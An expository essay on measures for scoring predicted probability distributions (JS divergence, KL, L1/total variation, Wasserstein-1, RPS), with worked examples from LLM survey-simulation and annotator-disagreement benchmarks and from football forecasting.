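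Conventions can vary even within one paper. Huang and colleagues report the divergence in nats in most of their tables, the divergence in bits in one, and the distance in several others. They explain this in an appendix and warn that distances and divergences are not directly comparable. The divergence between two ways of getting probabilities out of the same model is 0.64 bits, or 0.44 nats, which is smaller than the 0.50 nats between the smallest and largest Llama models. A reader who skipped the appendix could compare 0.64 with 0.50 and get the order wrong.

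A similar problem affects comparisons between papers. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system for simulating survey answers, originally reported to have a "Jensen-Shannon" similarity of 0.801. They report JS as a divergence and point out that the earlier score was 1 minus the distance. On a single question, a similarity of 0.80 would mean a divergence of 0.04, not 0.20.

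*Reward Model Perspectives* divides each JS distance by its largest possible value, so the base of the logarithm does not affect the result. Scoring (1, 0) against (0.5, 0.5) shows which convention a program uses. The result is 0.216 for the divergence in nats, 0.311 for the divergence in bits, 0.465 for the distance with natural logarithms and 0.558 for the distance with base 2.

### A poor forecast can score 0.93

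The main objection to JS divergence is that it gives bad forecasts good scores. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compare ways of scoring predictions of how human annotators will split over a label. One of the scores they test is 1 − JS in bits, so that 1 is a perfect score. Suppose the annotators split evenly and a model predicts (0.2, 0.8). The model misplaces 0.30 of the probability but scores 0.93. The overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 minus their total variation distance, is only 0.70.

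The gap always goes in this direction, because JS in bits never exceeds TV. Lin's 1991 paper contains the inequality behind this result, and the coin game gives a short proof. In bits, h(r) is 0 when r is 0 or 1, and 1 when r is ½. Between these points its graph curves above the straight lines that join them, so 1 − h(r) ≤ |2r − 1|. When r = pᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ), the right-hand side is |pᵢ − qᵢ|/(pᵢ + qᵢ). Multiplying by mᵢ, which is (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2, and adding up the categories gives

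JS(p, q) = Σ mᵢ (1 − h(pᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ))) ≤ ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = TV(p, q)

JS in bits equals TV when every category that differs between the vectors has probability zero in one of them. For example, a forecast of (0.7, 0, 0.3) for a target of (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a JS of 0.30 bits and a TV of 0.30. Osterreicher and Vajda also give a lower limit on JS, which is 0.066 bits for a TV of 0.30. A forecast that misplaces 30 percentage points can therefore score anywhere from 0.70 to 0.93 on the 1 − JS scale. The forecast (0.2, 0.8) scores near the top of that range because both vectors give substantial probability to both categories.

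Real surveys produce similarly flattering scores. Łajewska and colleagues tested a baseline that gives every answer the same probability. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, its average JS divergence was 0.051 nats. That converts to 0.93 on the 1 − JS scale, although the average overlap was only 0.75. Respondents simulated by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse, at 0.09 to 0.13 nats, but would still score 0.81 to 0.87 on the 1 − JS scale. In another survey, 57% of people chose the first answer to a question about limiting sugar, but only 34% of the simulated respondents did. The simulation got the majority wrong, yet its JS divergence was 0.03 nats, or about 0.96 on the 1 − JS scale.

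However, a scale can have fixed ends without being linear, and 0.93 correctly measures what JS was designed to measure. If a fair coin picks either (0.5, 0.5) or (0.2, 0.8) and an observer sees one draw from it, the observer still has, on average, 93% of the original uncertainty about which was picked. TV measures how often the observer can guess the pick correctly, which is ½ + TV/2 of the time, or 65% here. One draw is therefore weak evidence, but with ten draws from the same source, the observer would be right about 85% of the time.

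The curved scale also doesn't affect which of two forecasts has the lower JS divergence on a question. Kurniawan and colleagues generated random targets and forecasts with 10 or 100 categories and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 between the average overlap and the average of 1 − JS. They recommend reporting both, with more emphasis on overlap when readers need to interpret the number. Reporting a uniform forecast's score on the same questions next to a JS score also helps, since 0.93 is much less impressive when the uniform forecast gets 0.93 too.

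Taking the square root removes much of the distortion. For an evenly split target, the base-2 JS distance gives scores closer to the overlap:

| Forecast | 1 − JS divergence (bits) | 1 − JS distance (base 2) | Overlap (1 − TV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.927 | 0.730 | 0.70 |
| (0, 1) | 0.689 | 0.442 | 0.50 |

However, the distance is no longer an amount of information about the coin. It can also give a harsher score than the overlap, as the last row shows.

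## The case for L1 distance

Total variation distance (TV), which is half the L1 distance, is easier to explain than a JS score. It is the largest error a forecast makes in the probability it gives any event, and also the share of probability that would have to move to correct the forecast. A JS score measures how much an outcome tells an observer about which of two distributions it came from, when a hidden coin flip chose between them. Because TV limits the error on every event, L1 distance also limits how much someone can lose by acting on the forecast, provided the payoffs are bounded.

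### The largest error about any event

To find the event whose probability the forecast understates most, collect every category where the target is above the forecast and call this group G. For any event S,

p(S) − q(S) = Σ over S of (pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ Σ over G of (pᵢ − qᵢ)

because G contains all the positive differences and none of the negative ones. G is itself an event, so the right-hand side is the largest shortfall. The categories outside G have the largest excess, which is the same size because both vectors sum to 1. L1 is the shortfall plus the excess, so each of them is half of L1.

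For B, G contains only the first answer, which B gives 0.40 instead of 0.50. B also gives "second or third" 0.59 instead of 0.49. B's probability for any set of answers is off by at most ten points, compared with four for A and five for C. The shortfall in G's probability is also the amount of probability that has to move to correct the forecast. A needs to shift four points from the fourth answer to the first, because moving less would leave the first answer short.

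TV also measures how often simulated respondents must differ from real ones. If an analyst pairs each real respondent with one drawn from A's forecast, matching as many answers as possible, 96% of pairs match in the long run. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) applies this matching to actions that set off several random events in turn. Two runs of the sequence, each using a different set of probabilities, are identical until their first mismatch, so the chance that they differ is at most the sum of the steps' TVs. With a TV of 0.04 at each of five steps, the runs differ at most 20% of the time.

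### What acting on a forecast can cost

Suppose someone has to choose an action, and the payoff depends on the action and on which category occurs. All the payoffs lie within a range R, such as $0 to $10. Write Vp(a) for the expected payoff of action a under the target and Vq(a) for its expected payoff under the forecast. For any single action,

Vp(a) − Vq(a) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × payoff of a in category i

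Subtracting the lowest payoff from every payoff leaves this sum unchanged, because the differences pᵢ − qᵢ add up to zero. The payoffs then lie between 0 and R, and the sum is largest when the payoff is R on every category in G and 0 elsewhere. So for any action, the expected payoff calculated from the forecast is off by at most R × TV.

Now let b be the action that looks best under the forecast and a* the one that is best under the target. Choosing b costs

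Vp(a*) − Vp(b) = [Vp(a*) − Vq(a*)] + [Vq(a*) − Vq(b)] + [Vq(b) − Vp(b)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, since b does at least as well as a* under the forecast. Each of the other two is at most R × TV, so the loss is at most 2 × R × TV, which equals R × L1. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018) gives this guarantee as a loss of at most 2ε when TV is at most ε and utilities are at most 1.

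For example, a campaign can send each voter one of two leaflets. Leaflet X raises $10 from each voter who would give the first answer, and leaflet Y raises $7 from each voter who would give the second or third. Each leaflet raises nothing from other voters.

| | Expected from X | Expected from Y | Leaflet chosen | Loss per voter | Limit (L1 × $10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $5.00 | $3.43 | X | | |
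| A | $4.60 | $3.43 | X | $0 | $0.80 |
| B | $4.00 | $4.13 | Y | $1.57 | $2.00 |
| C | $5.50 | $3.15 | X | $0 | $1.00 |

B has the best KL score of the three but is the only one who picks the wrong leaflet. Some decisions lose the full limit of L1 × R. If the forecast is (0.5, 0.5), the target is (0.6, 0.4) and a correct guess pays $10, the two guesses look equally good. Someone who picks the second earns $4 on average instead of $6, and the $2 loss equals L1 × R (0.2 × $10).

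A low KL also limits the loss, since L1 is at most the square root of twice the KL, but this limit is never tighter than the one from L1 itself. In the leaflet example, KL limits the loss to $2.26 for A and $2.05 for B, and gives no limit for C.

The guarantee is for the worst case, so it does not predict the loss on a particular decision. If leaflet Y raised $10 instead of $7, X would still be slightly better, at $5.00 against $4.90. A would choose Y and lose ten cents, while C would choose X and lose nothing, although A has the lower L1. In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) used distributions generated by language models to choose which sushi to offer, set prices and stock goods. They compared the reward from acting on each distribution with the best possible reward, and found that general distances such as Wasserstein can mislead about which distribution leads to good decisions.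 They did not test L1, but the leaflet example shows that it can mislead in the same way. When the decision is known, it is better to score forecasts by the reward from acting on them.

The guarantee also needs a limit on payoffs. Kelly's gambler cares about growth rate, and on that scale going broke is an infinite loss, so C's L1 of only 0.10 guarantees nothing. Even when payoffs have a limit, one rare answer with very high stakes can make the guarantee useless. If the fourth answer could cost $10,000, A's L1 of 0.08 would guarantee only that the loss stays below $800.

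### Junk in the target

Some survey respondents click the wrong box, and some are bots. Suppose 2% of the replies in the four-answer example are junk and all of them land on the fourth answer. The target moves from (0.50, 0.30, 0.19, 0.01) to about (0.490, 0.294, 0.186, 0.030), and the scores change as follows.

| | L1, clean target | L1, 2% junk | KL, clean target | KL, 2% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
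| A | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.0256 | 0.0058 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.0209 | 0.0335 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.13 | infinite | infinite |

When two replies in a hundred are junk, B goes from winning narrowly on KL to losing by a wide margin. No L1 score changes by more than 0.03, and the L1 ranking stays the same.

*Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Outcomes with the Total Variation Distance* (Knoblauch and Vomfell, 2020) proves that contaminating a share ε of the data in any way changes the L1 distance to any forecast by at most 2ε. (The paper's "TVD" is the full sum, which is L1 here.) By the triangle inequality, the change is at most the L1 distance between the clean target p and the contaminated target (1 − ε)p + εz, where z is the distribution of the contamination. That distance is ε × L1(z, p), which is at most 2ε. In the example, the limit is 0.04. KL has no such limit, because contamination can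 land on a category to which the forecast gives almost no probability.

Their experiments fit models to data instead of scoring finished forecasts, but the results show which model scores best under each measure. They generated counts from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 3, and added a constant k to 15% of them. They then fitted a Poisson model twice, once by minimizing KL and once by minimizing L1, and repeated this on 100 datasets of 500 counts. With k = 0 the two fits were similar. As k grew, the L1 fit stayed closer to the true mean. The Poisson model with the lowest KL always has the same mean as the data, so a k of 10 moves the KL fit's mean from 3 to about 4.5. The L1 fit was also better when the contamination was extra zeros instead, and minimizing L1 gave higher predictive likelihoods on ten real classification datasets.

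L1 is harder to use for fitting. At most parameter settings, a model's distribution barely overlaps with the data, so L1 stays near its maximum and a search program can't tell which direction improves the fit. Knoblauch and Vomfell start their search from the maximum-likelihood fit, which is the fit that minimizes KL.

More importantly, nobody scoring a forecast can tell which replies are junk. If the extra 2% were real people, B would have given a 3% minority a third of its true share, and that error would barely affect its L1 distance. Jewson and colleagues point out that minimizing KL puts a large weight on getting the tails of a distribution right. They treat the choice of divergence as a subjective part of the analysis that should depend on what the decision maker needs.

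### Who uses L1, and why

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested how well language models predict the answers of groups such as Democrats or women. They made average total variation (TV) part of the task's definition and scored two crude strategies for comparison. Giving every answer the same probability gets 0.363, while putting all the probability on the group's most popular answer gets about 0.71. The second strategy does far worse, even though it uses information about the group's answers.

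*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets of human answers and tests 45 language models on them, gives the fullest defence. It uses TV rather than KL because TV is symmetric, has an upper limit and stays finite when a model gives zero probability to an answer people do give. JS has the same three advantages, and the paper acknowledges the first two, so its case against JS rests on TV being easier to interpret as a largest possible error.

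SimBench's score also relies on L1 directly measuring misplaced probability. The score is 100 × (1 − the model's TV / the uniform forecast's TV), so 50 means the model misplaces half as much probability as a uniform guess. In the four-answer example, the uniform forecast has a TV of 0.30, which gives A a score of 87, C 83 and B 67. SimBench divides by the uniform forecast's average TV over the whole dataset, because its TV is zero on any question where people split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than uniform guessing.

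*Beyond Facts* (2026), a benchmark of how well models estimate distributions from text, also uses TV because it is the least probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and because it always lies between 0 and 1.

LeWiDi is a recurring contest in predicting how annotators disagree. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that earlier editions used cross-entropy and that they dropped it because of the paper by Rizzi and colleagues. They now use L1 for datasets with unordered labels and a Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. In one unordered dataset, annotators judge whether a reply on social media is ironic. In another, they judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They can pick several of these labels, so the organizers compute L1 on the yes-or-no split for each label and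 average the three. Each text has only a few annotators, about five in the irony data, so the targets are noisy, which is a separate problem for L1. One team trained its system directly on L1 and tied for first place on irony.

The results of these benchmarks can be put side by side once they are all on the full L1 scale:

| | Best system's L1 | L1 of a simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Meister and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.73 (uniform) |
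| Hu and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.70 (uniform) |
| Leonardelli and colleagues, irony data | 0.42 | 0.52 (most frequent training distribution) |

The questions differ, so the first column cannot be used to rank the systems. It does show that the best system in each case still misplaced about a fifth of the probability.

### Nine properties, tested

Rizzi and colleagues list properties that a score for predicted label shares should have, and check scores against them for questions with two categories. By their count, L1 has all nine and cross-entropy has two. Cross-entropy is KL plus the entropy of the target, so the table adds a column for KL to show which of cross-entropy's failures remain once that entropy is subtracted. It covers eight of the nine properties.

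| Property | L1 | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping target and forecast changes nothing | yes | no | no |
| Scores have an upper limit | yes | only with smoothing | only with smoothing |
| The triangle inequality holds | yes | no | no |
| Adding the same amount to both probabilities changes nothing | yes | no | no |
| A perfect forecast gets the best score available for its target | yes | yes | yes |
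| The forecast with the smaller gap from the target scores better | yes | no | no |
| All perfect forecasts get the same score | yes | no | yes |
| Multiplying both vectors by a constant multiplies the score by it | yes | no | yes |

The ninth property, which they call transitivity, requires that if q is closer to the target than r is, then q is also closer to r than the target is. L1 does not have this property either, despite the tick in their table. With a target of 0.5 and forecasts q = 0.4 and r = 0.7, q is 0.1 from the target and r is 0.2 from it, but q and r are 0.3 apart.

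Subtracting the entropy from cross-entropy removes two of its failures, neither of which affected the ranking of forecasters who answer the same questions. Whether the others on the list count as failures depends on whether a scoring rule should have the properties that cross-entropy lacks.

Symmetry is the easiest property to dispute. Rizzi and colleagues want the score to stay the same when the forecast and the target are swapped. But outcomes come from the target, not the forecast, which is a reason to treat the two differently.

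Requiring a forecast with a smaller gap to the target to score better assumes the conclusion that L1 is the right measure. With two categories, L1 is twice the gap, so the requirement is just that a score rank forecasts as L1 does. Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) also meets it, but this is no extra evidence for L1, because with two categories Euclidean distance is L1 divided by √2. In the paper's example, the target is (0.9, 0.1) and the forecasts are (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3). L1 is 0.2 for the first forecast and 0.4 for the second, while KL is infinite for the first and 0.116 for the second. The paper calls the penalty on (1, 0) unfair, but an insurer would probably disagree, because that forecast treats an event with a one-in-ten chance as impossible.

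The triangle inequality is a better reason to prefer L1, because in practice it limits how much junk in the target can change an L1 score. The JS distance also satisfies the inequality.

### Small probabilities and scattered errors

The fourth property in the table, that adding the same amount to both probabilities leaves L1 unchanged, is also the main objection to it. Suppose the true share of "yes" is 0.50 on one question and 0.001 on another, and a forecaster says 0.51 and 0.011. L1 is 0.02 both times, but the second forecast makes "yes" look 11 times as common as it is. KL is 0.0002 for the first forecast and 0.0077 for the second, 38 times as much. An investigator would need about 15,000 replies to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the first forecast, and about 390 for the second.

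Whether that is a defect depends on what the scorer counts. In a town of 10,000 people, both forecasts put 100 people in the wrong group. A planner who has to print 100 extra forms does not care which group it was, but someone estimating how common a rare disease is would care a great deal, because an 11-fold error in that estimate could change the plan.

Rizzi and colleagues themselves criticise L1 when there are more than two categories. In one of their examples, the target is (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and the two forecasts are (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4). L1 is 0.8 for both, but the first forecast spreads the misplaced 0.4 of probability over three answers and still has the right favourite, while the second puts it all on one answer, which becomes the wrong favourite. KL and JS both score the first forecast slightly better (0.375 against 0.394 for KL, 0.103 against 0.107 for JS).

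In another example, with a misprint corrected, the target is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the forecasts are (0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.8). They think the first, whose error is concentrated on one answer, should score better because it makes fewer errors, but L1 is 0.4 for both. The example doesn't support KL or JS over L1, because both measures also tie. KL is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 in each case, because it doesn't depend on how a forecast divides probability among answers that nobody gives. Euclidean distance breaks the tie, but in favour of the scattered forecast (0.224 against 0.283).

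The two examples support opposite conclusions, so it is not clear that a score should generally prefer either concentrated or scattered errors. If it matters whether a forecast has the right favourite, a scorer can test that on its own. *Beyond Facts* does this with separate tasks that ask a model for the most frequent and second most frequent categories.

Breaking ties with Euclidean distance can also go badly wrong. For the target (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.7), one forecast puts 0.25 on each of the first four answers, which nobody gives, and another puts all its probability on the fifth. The first has the smaller Euclidean distance (0.911 against 0.990), although it doesn't overlap with the target at all. Its L1 distance is 2.0, the maximum, against 1.4 for the second.

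L1 is misleading when a forecast does not sum to 1. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found this when it scored the raw probabilities that a language model gave to each listed answer. The untrained model gave almost nothing to any of them, and its TV (half the L1 distance) could not rise above 0.5 because the target's shares sum to only 1. That score suggests a mediocre forecast, although the model had effectively made none. The problem can be fixed by adding an "anything else" category for the missing probability, which brings the TV close to 1, or by rescaling the forecast before scoring it.

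After the same researchers rescaled the probabilities, TV was exactly 1 on about 30% of questions because none of the untrained model's answers matched any answer in the target. In such cases JS is also at its maximum and KL is infinite, so a near miss scores the same as nonsense on all three.

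## The case for measures that respect the order of the categories

L1, KL and JS ignore how far apart the categories are, which makes sense for parties or airports but wastes information when the categories have an order. Suppose people rate a service from 1 to 5, and a fifth of them choose each rating. Forecast D has ten percentage points too few on rating 1 and ten too many on rating 2. Forecast E moves the same ten points from rating 1 to rating 5. All three measures score D and E equally, although D's error is only one rating away.

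| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Forecasts D and E both have an L1 of 0.20, a KL of 0.0575 and a JS of 0.0135, even though D puts some very unhappy customers in the unhappy category and E puts them in the delighted category.

Running totals distinguish the two. The next table shows the share of people at or below each rating. Rating 5 is left out because its running total is always 1.

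| Share at or below rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gap for D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap for E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Wasserstein-1 distance adds up the gaps, and the ranked probability score (RPS) adds up their squares. If Pₖ and Qₖ are the running totals of the target and the forecast, then

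W₁(p, q) = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

RPS(p, q) = Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)²

Wasserstein-1 is 0.1 for D and 0.4 for E, and RPS is 0.01 for D and 0.04 for E. Both measures are four times as large for E because its misplaced probability is four steps from where it belongs instead of one.

### Why running totals measure distance

Wasserstein-1 is the least work (probability times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' probabilities below each boundary. For example, the target has 0.4 of its probability below the boundary between ratings 2 and 3, and E has 0.3, so turning E into the target means moving at least 0.1 across that boundary. At every boundary, the probability moved across must be at least as large as the gap, so the work can't be less than the sum of the gaps. Matching the lowest probability on the scale in one distribution with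 the lowest in the other, and so on up the scale, achieves this minimum.

The result is measured in ratings, so E's score of 0.4 means that its answers are wrong by an average of 0.4 of a rating per person.

RPS is older than most of its current uses. Edward Epstein introduced it in 1969 for forecasts of ranked categories. Each squared gap is a quadratic score for a yes-or-no question, such as "is the rating 2 or lower?", so RPS grades the forecast on every such question and adds up the grades. Against a single outcome, the target's running total jumps from 0 to 1 at the category that occurred. Averaged over many outcomes, the score comes to

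Σ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ) + Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)²

Like the target's entropy in the average log score, the first sum doesn't depend on the forecast. This sum is 0.80 in the ratings example, so a perfect forecast has an average RPS of 0.80, while D averages 0.81 and E averages 0.84. The average RPS is lowest at q = p, so RPS is a proper score. Wasserstein-1 is not proper when the target is a single outcome.

Squaring also gives large gaps more weight. A third forecast, F, has probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Its gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so it ties with E on Wasserstein-1 at 0.4. But its RPS is 0.06 against E's 0.04, because a single gap of 0.2 adds as much to RPS as four gaps of 0.1.

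With two categories there is only one boundary, so order can't matter. Wasserstein-1 is then |p₁ − q₁|, which equals total variation (TV), or half of L1, and RPS is the square of TV. The sugar question that Łajewska and colleagues used has two options, and its TV and Wasserstein-1 are both 0.23. With K categories one step apart, Wasserstein-1 is between TV and (K − 1) × TV, because misplaced probability must move at least one step and at most K − 1. D is at the bottom of this range and E is at the top.

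### What a near miss costs

L1 limits the loss from acting on a forecast when payoffs lie within a range. Wasserstein-1 gives a similar limit, often a tighter one, when payoffs change gradually along the scale. Let uᵢ be the payoff of some action in category i. Rearranging the sum by running totals gives

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)uᵢ = −Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

If no action's payoff changes by more than c between neighbouring categories, the expected payoff calculated from the forecast is off by at most c × W₁ for any action. Choosing the action that looks best under the forecast therefore gives an expected payoff at most 2c × W₁ below that of the best action.

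If payoffs change by at most $1 from one rating to the next, they can differ by up to $4 over the whole scale. The L1 guarantee is then $4 × 0.2 = $0.80 for both forecasts, while the Wasserstein guarantee is $0.80 for E but only $0.20 for D.

This argument fails when payoffs jump between adjacent categories. Suppose a referendum poll offers the answers "strongly against", "slightly against", "slightly for" and "strongly for". A forecast that wrongly moves ten points from "slightly against" to "slightly for" has the same Wasserstein-1 distance as one that wrongly moves ten points from "slightly for" to "strongly for", but only the first error can lead to the wrong predicted winner. A campaign would do better to score the yes-or-no split on its own, even though the answers have an order.

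### How long is a step?

Running totals require only that the categories have an order, but a distance also requires a length for each step between adjacent categories. The formulas above set every length to 1, although nobody knows the right lengths for labels such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

Which forecast scores best can depend on this assumption. Suppose the four answers in the earlier example describe how often people swim (never, monthly, weekly or daily). The target was (0.50, 0.30, 0.19, 0.01), and the gaps between the forecasts' running totals and the target's are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04 for A; 0.10, 0.05 and 0 for B; and 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01 for C. The table scores these forecasts with equal steps and then with the answers placed at 0, 12, 52 and 365 days a year. With the second spacing, we multiply each gap, or squared gap, by the length of its step.

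| | W₁, equal steps | RPS, equal steps | W₁, days a year | RPS, days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.0048 | 14.6 | 0.584 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.0125 | 3.2 | 0.220 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.0027 | 4.1 | 0.065 |

When all steps between categories count equally, C scores best on both measures and B scores worst. When the steps are measured in days, B scores best on Wasserstein-1, because it is the only forecast with the right share of daily swimmers and the step up to daily is 313 days long. C still scores best on RPS, because squaring makes its one-point error on that step very small. A, which scores best on L1, scores worst in days because its four extra percentage points of daily swimmers raise the average from 17 days a year to 32.

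Some rankings don't depend on how the ratings are spaced. D's gap is never larger than E's at any boundary, so D scores at least as well as E under any spacing. This condition is quick to check, and when it fails, the scorer has to justify the spacing.

Numeric bins can have the same problem. The influenza forecasts described in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* use bins 0.1 percentage points wide up to 13%, then a single bin from 13% to 100%. "Don't know" is worse because it has no place on the scale. If a program lists it after "strongly disagree", a measure that uses the order will treat it as further from "agree" than "strongly disagree" is.

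When the answers are quantities, the distances between them are already defined. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had language models repeat nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how many units of a product to order, and used Wasserstein distance to compare the models' answers with those of human participants. Ordering 11 units when people ordered 10 is a small error in this setting, but L1 on exact quantities would treat it as a complete miss. The models often reproduced the direction of an experiment's effect but not the spread of human answers.

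### Which surveys and contests use it

Researchers usually choose the measure separately for each question. Leonardelli and colleagues use L1 for unordered labels. For their two datasets with rating scales, they use a Wasserstein distance, which weights the probability moved between two ratings by the difference in their positions. In one dataset, annotators rate sarcasm from 1 to 6. In the other, they rate how closely two questions paraphrase each other from −5 to 5.

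The paraphrase data shows why this matters for sparse targets. Only four annotators rate each pair, so at least seven of the eleven ratings have a frequency of zero. For the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the four ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. One possible forecast puts 25% on −4, 25% on −2 and 50% on 3, and another puts everything on −5. Neither overlaps with the target, so both have an L1 of 2, an infinite KL and the maximum JS. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 1.25 for the first forecast and 6.25 for the second.

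Survey simulations also use different measures for ordered and unordered questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with ten groups of respondents on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. It scored ordered questions by Wasserstein-1 divided by the length of the scale, and the rest by TV, then averaged over all the questions. Both measures run from 0 to 1, but an error like D's would score 0.10 if the five answers had no order and only 0.025 if they did, so a model looks better on a survey with more rating scales.

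Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, also use Wasserstein-1, divided by the number of options minus one. This formula, taken from Santurkar and colleagues (2023), treats neighbouring options as equally far apart. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models across three countries, and the worst result was 0.436, for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B on Chinese respondents. On a question with four options, that would mean moving answers an average of 1.3 steps.

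TV can hide such errors on ordered questions, as Łajewska and colleagues acknowledge about their own suite of measures. One of their questions asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong, with answers from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". Real respondents mostly chose one of the two extreme answers, while 99.8% of the simulated ones chose "not wrong at all". TV was 0.45 and Wasserstein-1 was 1.18, so the misplaced probability would have to move an average of 2.6 steps, out of a possible 3, to match the real answers.

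It also changed how their simulated respondents compared with a baseline that gives each question a bell-shaped distribution regardless of its content. On a survey about food and biomedical topics, the baseline's average TV was 0.36, within the three simulations' range of 0.33 to 0.38. Its average Wasserstein-1 was 0.66, worse than all three simulations, which scored 0.42 to 0.52.

### A Wasserstein score that ignored the order

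Łajewska and colleagues also report a coding error in the software released with an earlier survey simulator by Cao and colleagues (2025). The software passes two probability vectors to SciPy's function *wasserstein_distance*. That function takes the positions of the categories first and the probabilities as optional weights, so it treats each probability vector as a sample of positions.

For vectors of equal length, the function then sorts each one and averages the absolute differences. Sorting discards the order of the categories, which the measure is meant to take into account. D and E both become (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), so they both score 0.04 against the uniform target. A forecast of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for a target of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores a perfect 0, although its true Wasserstein-1 distance is 1.2. This forecast and target make a useful test of any program meant to compute the distance.

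The mistaken score measures whether the forecast is about as concentrated as the target. Cao and colleagues reported that training a model on survey data lowered it from 0.109 to 0.081. Łajewska and colleagues copied the error on purpose, to check that they had rebuilt the system correctly, and got 0.122 and 0.080. When they scored the rebuilt system with their own measures, training lowered TV from 0.50 to 0.26. The training did help, but the published Wasserstein figures don't show whether the remaining errors are between nearby categories.

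### Should a draw count as nearly a home win?

The opposing view is that a forecast should be graded only on the probability it gave to what happened. The log score is the only proper score that does this when there are three or more categories. Football has been a test case for the debate because a match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win, and one more away goal turns a narrow home win into a draw.

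*Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (Constantinou and Fenton, 2012) argued that football forecasts need a score that respects the order of the outcomes. If the winning lottery number is 10, a forecast of 9 is no better than one of 49, but if the temperature is 10 degrees, a forecast of 9 is better. Constantinou and Fenton invented five matches, each with a result and two forecasts, α and β, and argued that α was clearly better in all five. RPS gave α the better score every time, but none of the scoring rules in the nine earlier studies they reviewed did. The table uses the published probabilities, in the order home, draw, away. The paper divides RPS by two, which doesn't affect the ranking.

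| Match and result | α | β | RPS, α and β | Log score, α and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, home win | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0 and 0.010 | 0 and 0.105 |
| 2, home win | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.050 and 0.313 | 0.223 and 0.693 |
| 3, draw | (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.245 and 0.370 | 1.204 and 1.204 |
| 4, home win | (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) | 0.183 and 0.223 | 0.511 and 0.511 |
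| 5, home win | (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.195 and 0.200 | 0.562 and 0.511 |

The fifth match is the contentious one because β gave the home win more probability than α did but still has the worse RPS. Constantinou and Fenton defend this with the example of a gambler who wants to bet that the home team won't lose. α gives that event a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for β.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objects that one result can't show which forecast was better. If the true probabilities in the first match were β's, then β was the perfect forecast, and the home win was just the most likely result. The gambler's bet on the home team not losing is a yes-or-no question, so its forecasts should be scored as one. The fifth verdict is also fragile, because moving three percentage points of α's probability from the draw to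 the away win raises its RPS to 0.202, and β then scores better.

Wheatcroft's deeper objection is that we learn little from a home win about how probable the draw was, so we have no basis for rewarding the probability that a forecast gave to the draw.

Wheatcroft tested this by asking how many matches each score needs to identify a perfect forecaster. In one experiment, each result is drawn from distribution α or β with equal chance. The perfect forecaster always states the correct distribution, and the rival always states the other one. A score succeeds if it gives the perfect forecaster the better average after n matches. The log score generally did best on all five pairs of distributions, except at some very small values of n. On the fourth pair, RPS was clearly worse than both the log score and the quadratic (Brier) score, and it improved more slowly as matches were added.

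In the fourth pair, for example, both forecasts give a home win a probability of 0.6, so a home win is no evidence for one over the other, and the log score treats them equally. RPS gives α an advantage of 0.04 after every home win, whichever forecast is right, which adds noise. By a normal approximation, RPS needs about 60% more matches than the log score to be equally reliable.

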